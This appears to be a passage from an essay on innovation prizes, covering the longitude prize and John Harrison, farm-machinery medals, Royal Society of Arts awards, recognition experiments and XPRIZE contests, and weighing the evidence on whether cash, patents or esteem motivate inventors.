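By the 1760s astronomers had a serious alternative, the lunar-distance method. The moon moves against the stars by about half a degree an hour, so its position can serve as a clock that everyone can see. A navigator measures the angle between the moon and the sun or a star, uses tables of predicted angles to find the Greenwich time, and compares that with local time. An error of one sixtieth of a degree in the measured angle shifts the Greenwich time by nearly two minutes, which puts the calculated longitude off by almost half a degree.

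Harrison argued that nobody could measure so precisely from a moving deck. He added that the moon was too close to the sun for six days a month, and that for another 13 the navigator would have to use stars, which meant finding a clear horizon at night. That left 11 days a month when the method might work, if the sky was clear. Harrison was attacking a competitor, but some of these limits follow from the geometry.

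The lunar-distance method had an advantage over Harrison's watch because, once somebody had calculated the tables, a printer could make as many copies as sailors wanted. The Board paid the widow of the German astronomer Tobias Mayer a reward for his tables, and Maskelyne published the annual *Nautical Almanac* from 1766. Harrison calculated that lunar distances had cost the public at least £6,600 by 1767.

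Schaffer objects to treating the two methods as a simple contest between craftsman and astronomers, because navigators often used them together. On James Cook's voyages, they relied on speed and heading from day to day, used a sea clock every few weeks, and reset it from observations of the moon. Rewards made up only about a third of the Board's spending, which also covered publications and expeditions. The Act's £20,000 was one part of a much broader programme of research funding, so the prize should not be credited with everything the Board achieved.

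### The new conditions of 1765

In February 1765 the Board accepted that H4 had kept time within the strictest limit and recommended splitting the reward. Harrison would get £10,000 after explaining how the watch worked, and the rest, less earlier payments, once it was clear that other makers could produce similar ones. Parliament enacted these terms in May. The Act also required Harrison to hand over all four timekeepers, but did not specify how many more watches he would have to make or how the Board would test them.

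Harrison argued that he already had as much right to the £20,000 as a landowner had to his estate. He asked why the 1714 Act had specified a trial if the commissioners could demand whatever further proof they liked. He explained the watch under oath and received the first half of the money. He then waited seven months to learn how many more watches he had to make, and another eleven for the Board to propose a test. Under the proposal, the new watches would spend ten months with Maskelyne and two months aboard a ship, and the Board did not promise to pay even if they passed. The Board also published Harrison's drawings and kept H4, which he wanted as a pattern for his workmen.

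Maskelyne, by now Astronomer Royal, tested H4 at Greenwich for ten months from May 1766. He concluded that it could not be trusted to within a degree on a six-week voyage, but might be valuable alongside lunar distances. Much of the disagreement was about the daily rate, or how much the watch gained each day. In six weeks that Harrison picked out of the record, it gained 11 minutes 50 seconds, or 16.9 seconds a day. Uncorrected, that is an error of almost three degrees of longitude. Subtracting 16.9 seconds a day removes the error, but Harrison calculated that rate from the same six weeks, and a navigator must know the rate before sailing.

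A fairer check uses the rate of 18 or 19 seconds a day that Harrison says his family had told friends about the previous autumn. A navigator relying on that rate would have been wrong by 46 to 88 seconds after those six weeks, still within the two-minute limit. This supports Harrison, but it covers only a period he chose. He also excluded results from frosty weather and unusual positions, saying he had never guaranteed this watch for those conditions. The 1714 Act gave no guidance on which rate, period or conditions to use.

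Maskelyne had worked on the rival lunar-distance method, sat on the Board, and controlled the clock used to measure the watch's error. Harrison accused him of bias and of inventing observations. Siegel's *Law and Longitude* considers how a court might have ruled and concludes that the Board read the statute reasonably and was not improperly biased. Even so, Harrison was very unlikely to accept the result of a test run by someone with a stake in another method, however honestly Maskelyne ran it.

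Harrison eventually appealed to King George III, who tested a fifth timekeeper himself and told him to petition Parliament. Parliament granted him £8,750 in 1773, according to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia. With the £4,000 in grants and the £10,000 for the first half, he received about £22,750 over 36 years, more than the top reward. Khan (2015), in *Inventing Prizes*, is right that nobody ever officially won. But she also says that Harrison waited 47 years for compensation and then got it from somewhere other than the Board, which leaves out most of this money.

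Harrison wanted recognition as well as money. In 1767 he wrote that he could do without the rest of the reward, but "I will not descend into the Grave loaded with that Dishonour", meaning the suggestion that he had designed a trial to cheat the public. He was writing to win public support, so he had reason to stress his honour, and he kept pressing for the money. Still, the Board had already paid him £10,000 while casting doubt on his achievement, and he evidently did not regard the payment as a substitute for recognition.

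### Could one watch be a solution?

The Board had good reasons to ask for more. In *The historian and the longitude* (Oxford University Press, 2017), the historian Jim Bennett lists the questions it faced. Had H4 done well by chance, or because Harrison was exceptionally gifted? Could moderately competent makers produce such watches in reasonable numbers and at a price shipowners would pay? If the Board had paid out and nobody could make another, it would have failed publicly at its main task.

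Two successful voyages made luck an unlikely explanation, but both used the same watch, so they didn't show that other watches would work as well. Harrison thought others could eventually make similar ones for about £100 each, perhaps £70 or £80 with a simpler mechanism. Even at £100, a watch would have cost as much as the Astronomer Royal earned in a year. One of the watchmakers who had examined H4 told the House of Commons that he could make one as well as Harrison could. Another, Larcum Kendall, did make a copy, which Cook took to the Pacific. Kendall's copy showed that an expert could reproduce the watch with the original in front of him, but not that ordinary workshops could.

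Bennett thinks later events largely confirmed the Board's doubts. H4 never went into regular production, and the marine chronometer that John Arnold and Thomas Earnshaw developed towards the end of the century had a quite different design. He concludes that Harrison was not a major contributor to navigation. According to the Wikipedia article, however, Arnold built on Harrison's most important principles, and a defence of Harrison published by Oxford University Press (2020) argues that a balanced judgement requires a full understanding of the technology. Harrison had at least shown that a clock could do what the Act required.

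Much of the benefit came only when chronometers were widespread. In a study quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The importance of the chronometer* (2025), Martina Miotto and a co-author use climate, shipping and urbanization data to argue that the chronometer changed ocean routes and, through them, the growth of the British Empire and of cities outside Europe. The Board was right to care about production, because one excellent watch could not have had those effects.

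Even if Siegel is right that the law allowed further tests, the Board should have settled the question before Harrison sailed, because an entrant has to know how the judges will read the rules before spending decades on the work. The Clay Mathematics Institute now has to decide how to apply rules written before anyone had a solution. Khan adds that if a sponsor withholds a reward from someone who has met the conditions, later inventors will expect less from its offers and put in less effort. The Board's later history gives mixed evidence on this. Parliament rewrote the conditions in 1773 and 1774, and Arnold and other makers still brought the Board their timekeepers. They also quarrelled with it, as *Time Trials* (Baker, Dunn and colleagues, 2025) recounts, and we cannot tell from the archive how many inventors stayed away.

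### Whether the rewards changed what inventors did

The prize may not have caused Harrison's success. The earlier rewards offered abroad had produced no solution, and Khan suggests that the profits from a solution might have been enough incentive without a state reward. French makers were also progressing independently.

Burton and Nicholas (2017), in *Prizes, patents and the search for longitude*, compiled a new dataset of people who worked on marine chronometers, rather than studying Harrison alone. They examined when inventors entered the field and whether they took out patents, which the 1714 Act did not forbid. They argue that the prize attracted key inventors, that the Board's interim payments helped finance research, and that patents encouraged inventors to disclose their designs. The inventors were very likely to patent, so many were evidently pursuing sales as well as the Board's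 money.

An earlier version of the study, *Prizes, Patents and the Search for Longitude* (Nicholas, 2015), found that the timing of the Board's payments did not systematically affect entry or patenting. This is compatible with the later argument, because other inventors could learn little about their own chances from a payment to Harrison, and the large reward had been on offer since 1714. Because the offer stood for so long, it is difficult to estimate what inventors would have done without it. The claim that the prize attracted key people therefore seems plausible for Harrison, who came to London looking for both support and the rewards, but less certain for the field as a whole.

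Patenting also increased after the Board's era, as makers gradually refined the chronometer. Works in Progress' *Why innovation prizes fail* (2022) argues that prizes are better at promoting refinements than revolutions. The longitude case fits this claim rather badly, since the prize is most closely associated with Harrison's unconventional watch, and much of the refinement came later from makers who could sell or patent their improvements.

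### Qualities that the rules leave out

Parliament could specify accuracy in miles, but in 1714 it would have found it much harder to specify how simple a mechanism should be, because nobody knew whether the answer would be a clock, a table or something else. In the model mentioned earlier, from *A theory of grand innovation prizes* (Galasso, Mitchell and Virág, 2018), a patent rewards the qualities that the prize rules cannot measure.

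For example, suppose a watchmaker can meet the accuracy standard with an intricate design for £4,000, or spend another £2,000 to produce a simpler design that ordinary workshops could copy. A £20,000 prize pays the same for either, so a maker who cares only about money stops at the intricate design. But suppose the winner also keeps a patent, worth £1,000 on the intricate design and £5,000 on the simpler one because more shipowners would buy it. The simpler design then brings in £4,000 more for an extra £2,000 of work, so the maker produces it.

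The cash still matters, because a patent by itself can lead inventors to rush out a poor version before a rival does. A prize can counter that by paying only for work that reaches a set quality. *A theory of grand innovation prizes* recommends cash alone, with the technology free for everyone to use, when the sponsor can easily describe the solution it wants, and both cash and patent rights when it can't.

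By that test, the longitude problem called for both. Arnold's career is at least consistent with the theory, since he held patents and from about 1783 sold many chronometers at far lower prices than Harrison's design would have allowed. But many other watchmakers could enter the trade only after those patents expired at the end of the 1790s, so the patents that rewarded his cheaper design probably also kept prices higher for more than a decade.

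A patent also rewards only the qualities that buyers will pay for. It would have done little for Mayer's lunar tables, which were most useful if every ship could have a cheap copy. The Board paid for the tables and had them published.

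## Cash and medals compared: the statistical evidence

Harrison wanted both money and honour, so his career cannot show how hard he would have worked for either alone. The Royal Agricultural Society of England provides a better test because it ran similar contests for a century and varied the rewards, offering cash for some farm machines, medals for others and sometimes both.

### A century of farm machinery

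Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2011), in *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, collected the society's records from 1839 to 1939, which cover 15,032 entries and 1,986 awards. A year before each annual show, the society published a list of the machines it wanted and the reward for each. Anyone could enter, though non-members paid five shillings. Judges tested the machines on working farms and withheld the prize if none was good enough. In 1877 they refused a gold medal to every sheaf-binding machine, including one from the American manufacturer Cyrus McCormick. A year later they gave the medal to an improved McCormick machine.

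The cash prizes averaged about a third of the price of a single machine, and makers told the society in 1848 that even winners did not recover their costs. But a typical show drew about 100,000 visitors, and a winner could advertise the award for years.

Brunt and colleagues measured the effect of each reward by comparing the number of entries in a category when the society offered more or less for it. This comparison could mislead, because the society may have favoured fields where inventors were already busy. But from 1856 to 1872 it followed a three-year rotation set in 1855: tillage and drainage, then growing and harvesting, then the preparation of crops and animal feed. The society therefore could not adjust the rotation to match what inventors were working on. If entries rose whenever a category's turn came, the prizes were probably the cause.

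| Change in the society's offer | Entries, 1839–1939 | Entries, 1856–1872 |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as much cash in total | +7% | +12% |
| Twice as many cash prizes of the same average value | +23% | +22% |
| One more gold medal, ignoring any cash | +53% | +144% |
| One more gold medal, with the same cash | +22%, possibly chance | +11%, possibly chance |
| One more silver medal, with the same cash | +9% | No change |

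Brunt and colleagues conclude that medals mattered more than money, but the entry figures only partly support this. The society tended to add cash in the categories where it offered a gold medal, so an estimate that ignores cash attributes the effect of both to the medal. In the main estimate that allows for cash, the gold medal's effect is small enough to be due to chance. In another version, which replaces the controls for each year with the previous year's entries and attendance, the effect rises to 89% for the rotation years. The society offered only 16 gold medals over the whole period, and not all of them in the rotation years, so a few unusual contests could have produced the result.

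The number of cash prizes gives better evidence that recognition attracted entrants. Doubling the number brought in over a fifth more entrants, while raising the average value brought in no more. Entrants apparently cared more about their chance of winning something than about how much it paid. This makes sense if a cash prize was also an honour. When William Ball won seven sovereigns for a deep plough in 1853, he also won the society's approval. Comparing cash with medals therefore doesn't separate the effect of money from that of recognition.

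The size of the cash prize may still have mattered more than these figures suggest. The society offered one of its largest prizes, £500, for a steam cultivator, which few firms could have built. If big prizes were generally offered for machines that were hard to build, they would have attracted few entrants even if every maker wanted the money.

### Whether the prizes produced more inventions

A maker can enter a machine that is already on sale, so more entries don't necessarily mean more inventions. Brunt and colleagues therefore also counted British patents in each category. In the rotation years, one additional gold medal was associated with about 12% more patents in the year of the show, controlling for cash, while doubling the cash was associated with an increase of less than 1%. They also counted only the patents whose owners later paid £50 to renew them, since renewal suggests that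 an invention was valuable. One additional gold medal was associated with 23% more of these patents, but that estimate becomes uncertain after controlling for cash.

These results favour medals more clearly than the entry figures do, but they are fragile. Brunt and colleagues found no effect on patents over the full century, or over 1853 to 1880, which includes the rotation years. They argue that estimates from outside the rotation should be too high, because the society could favour busy fields in those years. If so, the lack of any effect over the longer periods is odd. Inventors who knew when their category's turn would come may also have delayed their patents until then, which Brunt and colleagues acknowledge would inflate their results.

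Prizes may also just move inventors from one kind of machine to another. Of the 705 people who entered between 1856 and 1872, 454 entered at least twice, and 95 of them changed category. Larger rewards did not make a change noticeably more likely. In 2011 Brunt and colleagues concluded that redirected effort could not explain the increase in patents, but in the published article, *Inducement prizes and innovation* (2012), Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas accept that it explains part of the increase.

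Among inventors who never entered the society's contests, one more gold medal was also associated with 36% more renewed patents. Unless these inventors had planned to enter and then changed their minds, they were not working for the medal. Brunt and colleagues think these inventors used the prize list to learn which machines were in demand. A gold medal would have been a useful sign of demand because the society offered so few. In that case, some of the increase in patents came from information about the market, and a sponsor might have achieved that part by publishing a list of problems without any reward.

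### Esteem or advertising

Many of the entrants were manufacturers, and the show catalogues listed the prices of their machines. Brunt and colleagues therefore lean towards the view that medals attracted entrants mainly as advertising. According to Khan, Samuel Sidney, who studied exhibition prizes for ten years and published his conclusions in 1862, similarly thought that prizes generally did little for invention but helped manufacturers market their products.

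The complaints of established manufacturers also suggest that medals were valuable as signals to customers. In 1855 a group objected that the prizes stimulated competition too much. The next year another manufacturer complained that somebody would always be looking for an improvement. Firms with a good reputation had little to gain from a medal and could lose customers to a newcomer who won one. They would have had less reason to object if medals had brought only admiration.

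Even so, the figures do not rule out esteem as a motive, because a gold medal brings more admiration than a silver one as well as more customers. If signal value was the main motive, firms with more to sell should have responded more strongly, but Brunt and colleagues do not make that comparison.

### When a prize cost the inventor a patent

The agricultural society let inventors keep their patents, but the Royal Society of Arts made them choose between a patent and an award. In *Prestige and Profit*, Khan (2017) matched a random sample of about 2,500 of the Royal Society of Arts' awards, from 1754 to 1850, with patent records. She found that 14.8% were for things an inventor could have patented, and even in manufacturing the share was only 37.3%.

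Khan concludes that the ban on patents left the society mostly with minor improvements. John Morris, a carpenter from Greenwich, gave up an award of 20 guineas for his window shutters so that he could patent them. Adam Scott of Guildford accepted 30 guineas for a plough on condition that he sold it for two and a half guineas, then sold it at four times that price under a patent in someone else's name. The society barred him from further awards.

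The low share of patentable work also reflects what the society chose to reward. Between 1754 and 1782, more than half of its spending on awards went to the arts and miscellaneous items, including many drawings and paintings that nobody could have patented. The manufacturing figure is therefore better evidence than the overall figure of what inventors chose.

Members of the society disagreed about whether money or honour worked better. Henry Baker, a naturalist, teacher and member, expected cash to motivate artisans and the approval of their peers to motivate scholars and gentlemen. The awards roughly followed this division, with gold medals going disproportionately to agriculture, where many winners were landowners. Khan credits the society's awards with getting more than 20 million trees planted, mostly by the landed gentry. Landowners had little to advertise, so the planting may be the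 best evidence in the society's records that esteem motivated people. But trees also made an estate more valuable, and some landowners would have planted them anyway.

The society's medals were also worth money. In the 1780s a gold medal was worth about £15, while the average cash prize in the eighteenth century was about £17. A winner who sold a gold medal could get nearly as much as a typical cash prize, so a preference for one over the other is weak evidence of how much the winner valued honour.

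Successful inventors did accept medals when they gave up little by doing so. Bryan Donkin, an engineer and a vice-president of the society, patented his main inventions in printing and textiles but received gold medals for two minor instruments. Jacob Perkins, an American who had moved to England, received three medals in 1820 for inventions he had already patented in the United States. Both men evidently valued medals, though Donkin's choices suggest that he valued them less than a good patent.

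Khan also counted the patents filed in each field by 1890, and found that the society's medals tended to go to fields with fewer of them. She takes this as further evidence that the prizes attracted weaker inventions. But the society refused patented inventions, so its medals would have gone mostly to fields with few patents regardless of how the medals affected inventors. Her sample also contains only winners, so it cannot show how many other people the prizes encouraged to try.

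### How far the two studies conflict

Khan objects that the agricultural society's entrants could have both a prize and a patent, so Brunt and colleagues could not observe which they preferred. She is right. Inventors at the Royal Society of Arts had to give up the patent to receive a medal, and this difference in the rules explains much of the apparent conflict between the findings. A maker interested mainly in sales would welcome a medal that helped to sell a machine, but would refuse one that meant giving up the patent. Both findings therefore fit the view that recognition is most useful to people with something to sell.

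The two studies disagree about whether committees can choose good targets. Khan argues that the Royal Society of Arts could not foresee which technologies would matter, and that British industrialisation owed little to its prizes. Brunt and colleagues found that almost two thirds of the important agricultural inventions listed by the economist Jacob Schmookler were among the agricultural society's entries. This shows that good inventors entered the contests, but not that the prizes caused their inventions. The agricultural society may also have had an easier job than the Royal Society of Arts, since it could test ploughs against each other and its members knew what farmers needed.

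Khan argues more broadly that famous stories have given prizes too much credit. She searched the French records and found that Louis Daguerre had no French patent on photography to sell, though economists often say that the French government bought one from him in 1839 and made it free to all. Daguerre had told the legislature that he could not patent his process, and with help from the politician François Arago he obtained a pension of 10,000 francs a year. He then patented the process in England through an agent and offered to sell that patent to the British government, which declined the next day.

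The story of margarine has similar gaps. Napoleon III offered a prize for a cheap substitute for butter, and Hippolyte Mège-Mouriès won it. He also patented his invention in several countries, and the buyers of his Dutch and American rights made the improvements that turned margarine into a marketable product. Inventors elsewhere were looking for a butter substitute before the prize was offered. The prize may still have had an effect, but nobody can tell how large it was from an account that leaves out the patents.

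Khan also studied Britain's most eminent inventors and found that fewer than 40% had received any award. An elite education doubled an inventor's chance of getting one, while scientific or technical training made no significant difference. If investors and other inventors know that a jury favours the well connected, they will learn little from its verdict and may not admire the winner.

### Crystal Palace and Meiji Japan

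Moser and Nicholas (2013), in *Prizes, Publicity and Patents*, studied the recognition prizes that juries gave to exhibits at the Crystal Palace in London in 1851. American patenting then rose by 40% in the technologies that won prizes, compared with those that did not. The result held after they allowed for earlier trends and the quality of the inventions.

They also looked at technologies described on the front page of *Scientific American*, and concluded that publicity for promising fields may explain much of the prizes' effect. An inventor who reads about a prizewinning machine may start improving it without seeking a medal. As with the agricultural society's prize list, the award may have worked by directing attention to a problem.

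Khan warns against treating such exhibits as a fair sample of invention. Only 499 of the 13,937 exhibitors in 1851 came from the United States, and firms that went to international exhibitions were often looking for export customers. This makes it harder to generalise from the result, but it does not explain why winning technologies did better than losing ones from the same exhibition.

Japan used prizes on a much larger scale in the Meiji era, when its government was modernising the economy. *Hybrid Innovation in Meiji, Japan* (Nicholas, 2013) reports that organisers had awarded 1.2 million prizes at 8,503 competitions by 1911. Most were not cash. The competitions strongly increased patenting, especially in less developed prefectures, and also increased it in neighbouring prefectures that had no prizes.

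That is about 140 prizes per competition, so an ordinary award can hardly have been rare. The increase in neighbouring prefectures also suggests that people were learning from the exhibits as well as competing for awards. Nicholas's results are good evidence that competitions can encourage invention without large cash prizes, but they don't show that people invented because they wanted recognition.

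### Experiments with recognition

An experiment can give recognition at random, which avoids the problem that prizes tend to go to promising people and fields. Gallus (2016), in *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards*, did this on the German-language Wikipedia, where volunteers write the articles. She worked with experienced contributors to create a monthly award for newcomers. After excluding vandals and advertisers, she chose 150 newcomers at random each month and posted a small picture and a message on their personal pages. An official page listed the winners.

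Over 11 months, 1,617 newcomers in Gallus's final sample received the award and 2,390 did not. In the month after the award, 42% of winners and 35% of the others made at least one contribution. A difference remained when she counted only edits to articles (36% against 32%), and winners were still more likely to contribute in each of the next four quarters.

Most contributors used pseudonyms, so the award could bring them no money and little career benefit. The study therefore comes closer to isolating esteem than any of the historical studies. But winners also became more willing to do routine work behind the scenes, which suggests that the award may have made them feel part of the community, and that is not quite the same as feeling admired. Because the award was a surprise, Gallus measured how people responded to getting it, not how hard they would have worked to win it.

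A study of blood donors by Lacetera and Macis, which Gallus cites, is closer to an inducement prize because the donors knew about the medals beforehand. The medals encouraged donations only when the organisers presented them publicly. Donors have nothing to sell, so this suggests that they wanted esteem. The comparison with inducement prizes is limited, however, because giving blood takes little time and donors know that they can do it.

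Recognition at work can affect a person's career, which makes esteem harder to isolate. Gallus, Jung and Lakhani (2019), in *Recognition Incentives for Internal Crowdsourcing*, ran an experiment on NASA@WORK, a website where NASA staff and contractors can help solve problems from other parts of the agency. NASA had stopped paying for contributions after budget cuts in 2013. The researchers sent emails to 7,455 registered users, divided at random into four groups. One group received an ordinary reminder. The others also read that contributors would get one of three kinds of recognition:

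- a letter to their managers praising their skills
- a pin and a letter of appreciation, which colleagues could see
- a place on an online wall of fame and a mention in the site's bulletin and tweets.

In the following week, 3.7% of those who got the ordinary reminder logged in. The promise of a letter to managers raised the odds of logging in by about 45%, which would take that figure to roughly 5.3%. The pin raised the odds by 34%, but this could be chance, and so could the smaller effect of the wall of fame. Because the estimates for the letter and the pin are close, the experiment does not show that recognition from managers works better than recognition from colleagues.

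The letter may have worked as permission as well as a reward. Staff said in interviews that they doubted whether their managers approved of time spent on the site, and the promise of a letter suggested that this was acceptable. The letter could also help with promotion, so some of its value may have been as a signal to others in the organisation. The researchers counted logins because very few people posted anything, so they could not tell whether recognition led to better solutions.

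The interviews suggested that the value of recognition depends on how much a person already has. An administrative staff member was excited by the idea of a pin because people in that job rarely got one. An engineer thought it would be a bad sign if a pin from the site was someone's proudest achievement.

An award's scarcity also matters. In *Employee Recognition and Performance*, the researchers gave unannounced public recognition to people hired for a short data-entry job. Performance improved most when only some workers, but not too few, were recognized. Most of the improvement came from workers who were not recognized, probably because they wanted to match the others. In a contest, this would be an argument for naming several good entrants as well as the winner.

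Sponsors sometimes worry that material rewards will weaken people's other reasons for working. Gallus notes that small payments to volunteers often do worse than no payment. In a technology company, however, Gibbs, Neckermann and Siemroth found no sign of this. The company divided 19 teams at random and rewarded employees in some of them for ideas that it approved. The quality of ideas rose substantially, and more people took part. Both findings could be correct, because paid employees may be used to being rewarded for their work.

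### Recognition prizes and the growth of research fields

The largest study of scientific awards, by Jin, Ma and Uzzi, examined what happens to a research topic after someone working on it wins a prize. It covered 400 scientific prizes, including the Nobel Prize and the Turing Award, which were given about 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007. The study compared the winners' topics with topics that had not won. Within ten years, the winning topics had about 40% more papers and 33% more citations on average. They also kept more of their scientists and attracted more new ones, according to Physics World's *Scientific fields that are awarded prizes see subsequent research boon, finds study*.

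The prize money cannot have paid for this growth directly, because it went to the winners and much of the extra work came from other scientists. A large prize may still have helped by attracting press coverage. Scientists who moved into a winning field may have hoped to win a prize themselves, or expected to find grants and jobs more easily there. Juries may also be good at picking fields that are about to grow, in which case some of the difference would have appeared without any prize.

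Reschke, Azoulay and Stuart reported in 2018 that prizes can take attention away from work neighbouring the winning field. If some of the topics that Jin, Ma and Uzzi used for comparison lost papers and citations as a result, the 40% figure overstates how much research the prizes added. Sponsors therefore have reason to choose a prize's subject carefully, since the neglected work may be just as useful.

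### Which motives the studies can isolate

The table lists the studies by how well they separate the purse, signal value and esteem. "None" means the researchers found an effect but could not attribute it to one of the three.

| Study | What the researchers compared | Motive they can isolate |
|---|---|---|
| Gallus, Wikipedia | Newcomers with and without a symbolic award | Esteem, mixed with a sense of belonging |
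| Gallus and colleagues, NASA | Emails with and without a promise of recognition | Recognition as a whole, mixed with permission |
| *Employee Recognition and Performance* | Groups of workers with and without public recognition | Recognition as a whole, mixed with conformity |
| Brunt and colleagues, farm machinery | Entries and patents as cash and medals varied | The purse, in part |
| Boudreau and colleagues, TopCoder | Programming contests with and without cash | The purse, weakly, because the cash was not random |
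| Khan, Royal Society of Arts | Awards and patents where inventors had to choose | None |
| Moser and Nicholas, Crystal Palace | Patents in winning and losing technologies | None |
| Nicholas, Meiji Japan | Patents in prefectures with and without prizes | None |
| Jin, Ma and Uzzi, scientific prizes | Growth of winning and other research topics | None |
| Reschke, Azoulay and Stuart, scientific prizes | Attention to work near a winner's | None |

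The studies that best isolate the effect of recognition involve small tasks. A Wikipedia contributor had to make one edit in a month, and a NASA employee had to log in once. People may do that much for a little appreciation but still refuse to spend years on a machine that could fail. The agricultural society's entrants did build machines, but most could expect to sell them, so the figures cannot show what they would have done for recognition alone.

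The evidence on cash has the opposite limitation. The size of a prize seemed to matter little in the farm-machinery contests, but those prizes covered only a fraction of the entrants' costs. A prize large enough to cover the full cost might attract people who could not otherwise afford to try. The figures suggest that a sponsor with a small budget, whose entrants have something to sell, would do better to offer several well-publicised awards than one slightly larger one. They are little help in judging whether a $5 million prize would work as well as a $10 million one. For contests of that size, researchers have mostly had to rely on evidence such as interviews with XPRIZE teams and a study of DARPA participants.

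A sponsor could learn more by announcing several similar contests and randomly choosing which pay cash and which get extra publicity. Researchers already run experiments inside working contests. Boudreau and Lakhani's *Innovation Experiments* describes a programme that did so while solving practical problems for NASA and Harvard Medical School. To separate signal value from esteem, the sponsor could also let some winners choose between a public announcement and a private recommendation to investors or employers.

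## Who enters and what they spend: XPRIZE

Farm machinery makers risked fairly little on each show and could usually sell what they built, but entrants in the largest modern prizes may spend millions of dollars on something nobody has agreed to buy. XPRIZE's contests are the best known of these prizes, and several researchers have asked the entrants why they took part.

### The Orteig Prize as a model

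Peter Diamandis, XPRIZE's founder, modelled his first contest on the Orteig Prize. Schroeder's thesis, *Prizes as a Means to Foster Innovation*, traces the idea to 1994, when Diamandis's colleague Gregg Maryniak finished a book about Lindbergh's flight. Diamandis thought Lindbergh had changed how the public saw aviation and wanted the same for private spaceflight. Figures in Schroeder's earlier report, *The Application and Administration of Inducement Prizes in Technology* (2004), seem to support him: US airlines carried 5,782 passengers in 1926 and 173,405 in 1929, and applications for pilot's licences rose by 300% in 1927.

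These figures don't show what the Orteig Prize itself achieved. According to Schroeder, teams made little progress until the Wright radial engine appeared in 1926. With that engine, somebody would probably have flown the route before long even without a prize. The contest may have had more effect on who flew first and how many people watched than on whether the flight happened. Leverage figures also don't count the people lost in the contest. Two men died when René Fonck's aircraft crashed on take-off, and a French crew disappeared after setting out from Paris.

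### The Ansari contest

In 1996 the XPRIZE Foundation offered $10 million to the first non-governmental team to build a reusable craft that could carry three people and fly it to an altitude of 100 km twice within two weeks. Teams had to raise at least 90% of their money privately. Kay (2011), in *Managing Innovation Prizes in Government*, reports that the organisers chose a purse large enough to interest small companies but too small to attract the traditional aerospace industry. Twenty-six teams from seven countries registered.

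The foundation did not have the $10 million when it announced the contest, and companies hesitated to put their logos on a craft that might kill its crew. In 2001 the foundation instead paid $5 million for a "hole-in-one" insurance policy, which covers prizes that entrants are unlikely to win. The insurer needed an end date to calculate the premium, so the contest gained a deadline. The insurer would provide the purse if a team succeeded by the end of 2003, and the foundation could extend the cover for another year. A large gift from the Ansari family helped to pay for the policy, and the foundation renamed the contest after them.

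Aircraft designer Burt Rutan and Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen won the prize through their company, Mojave Aerospace Ventures. Their craft, SpaceShipOne, made its two prize flights in late September and on 4 October 2004, less than three months before the insurance ran out. Allen paid for the project, which cost about $30 million, three times the purse.

Mojave could then sell its technology. Schroeder's thesis values its contract with Richard Branson's Virgin Group at $121 million, while his 2004 report gives $100 million for five larger craft. Branson planned to start carrying passengers in 2007 at about $200,000 each, and early forecasts put revenue at $600 million over five years. Virgin Galactic did not make its first commercial flight until 2023.

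### What entrants said they wanted

Kay studied the Ansari contest and the Northrop Grumman Lunar Lander Challenge using documents, questionnaires, and interviews with participants, organisers and industry experts. The lunar lander contest ran from 2006 to 2009 and offered $2 million for rockets that could take off and land vertically, as they would have to on the Moon. Twelve small American teams took part. One of the two winners, Masten Space Systems, spent about $2.5 million to win $1.15 million.

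Kay concludes that the chance to learn, gain credibility, build a reputation or start a business may have attracted unconventional entrants more than the prize money did. These entrants included students, volunteers, independent inventors and new entrepreneurs. In the Lunar Lander Challenge, teams could show their ability by flying in front of government and company officials, and NASA's sponsorship suggested that contracts might follow. Students mostly wanted practical experience, which is neither money nor recognition.

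The teams that did most of the work may not have shared these motives. Only three of the 26 Ansari teams made a test flight, two scheduled an attempt at the prize, and one made the attempt. Most Lunar Lander entrants did build and fly a vehicle. Counting how many teams mention each motive gives a team that never got beyond drawings the same weight as the winner. One of the experts Kay consulted thought that serious entrants usually had their own funding and goals beyond the contest.

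Teams' motives can also change over several years. *Motivations to participate in grand challenges* (Garaus, Lettl and Schirg, 2016) compared teams in the Ansari contest and the Google Lunar XPRIZE, a later race to the Moon. It found that idealism was important in the decision to enter, and that idealistic teams reacted differently from others to the same events. Good news about the prize made teams care more about external rewards. Good news from elsewhere, presumably an outside contract for example, could lead a team to drop out. After bad news, teams either withdrew or found new reasons to carry on, which Garaus and colleagues call "winning despite losing" strategies.

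This last finding weakens the interview evidence that recognition motivates entrants. A team that expects to lose has good reason to decide that it entered for the publicity or the experience. If researchers ask about motives late in a contest or after it ends, some answers will be justifications developed during the contest. Asking every team about its motives at registration and at fixed intervals afterward would show how often this happens.

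### The automotive XPRIZE

Murray, Stern and colleagues (2012) came closer to this in *Grand Innovation Prizes* by studying a contest while it was running. The Progressive Insurance Automotive XPRIZE offered $10 million for cars that were suitable for production and could travel at least 100 miles on the energy in a gallon of petrol. The researchers interviewed teams, organisers and sponsors, attended the main events and surveyed participants periodically.

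According to MIT News' *Using prizes to spur innovation* (2012), 111 teams entered 136 vehicles, paying mostly with their own money and that of friends and family. Together they spent far more than the purse, and three teams each spent more than they could have won. Entrants said their reasons for competing included publicity, new markets and fun, and for many of them winning was not an important motive. Murray therefore argues that spending more than the purse was not necessarily inefficient, since the teams got other benefits from taking part.

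The contest did draw in new people. In *Incentive competitions as a policy tool for technological innovation*, a thesis from the same project, Campbell found that 35% of the teams had not existed before, and that 17% of the existing teams had not worked on vehicles. This is some evidence that the prize led to work that would not have happened otherwise, because a team formed for the contest was not already building the car. But some of its members may have been, and a new team may add little to what existing companies know.

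Campbell's results also complicate the view that recognition matters more than money. Teams motivated by money and by competition tended to do better in the contest, while those motivated by recognition tended to do worse. Teams that cared about their reputation put in more effort, and those that entered for fun put in less. These are correlations within a single contest, and weak teams may have stressed recognition because they did not expect to win money. But they are consistent with the idea that recognition attracts many entrants, while the purse matters more to the few with a chance of winning it.

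Many teams left early. Insurance Journal (2010) reported that 41 teams with 51 cars had passed the design judging by that January. Bhushan, in *The incentives and disincentives of innovation prizes*, surveyed teams that dropped out and found that they had seen the contest as a way to raise money for their projects but could not raise enough. Being an XPRIZE entrant evidently did not impress investors enough, although the dropouts still thought prizes were an ideal way to bring about radical change. A prize that pays only at the end may therefore lose both bad teams and good teams that lack money.

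After the contest had begun, the organisers also had to split it into two divisions and add two races. Murray thinks such changes are almost inevitable, and warns sponsors that events, publicity and administration can make a prize unexpectedly expensive to run.

### How much the Ansari teams spent

The contest formula can estimate what a win was worth from total spending. If 26 equal teams spent $100 million in total, a win must have been worth about $104 million to each. The purse accounts for $10 million of that, and the other $94 million might be recognition.

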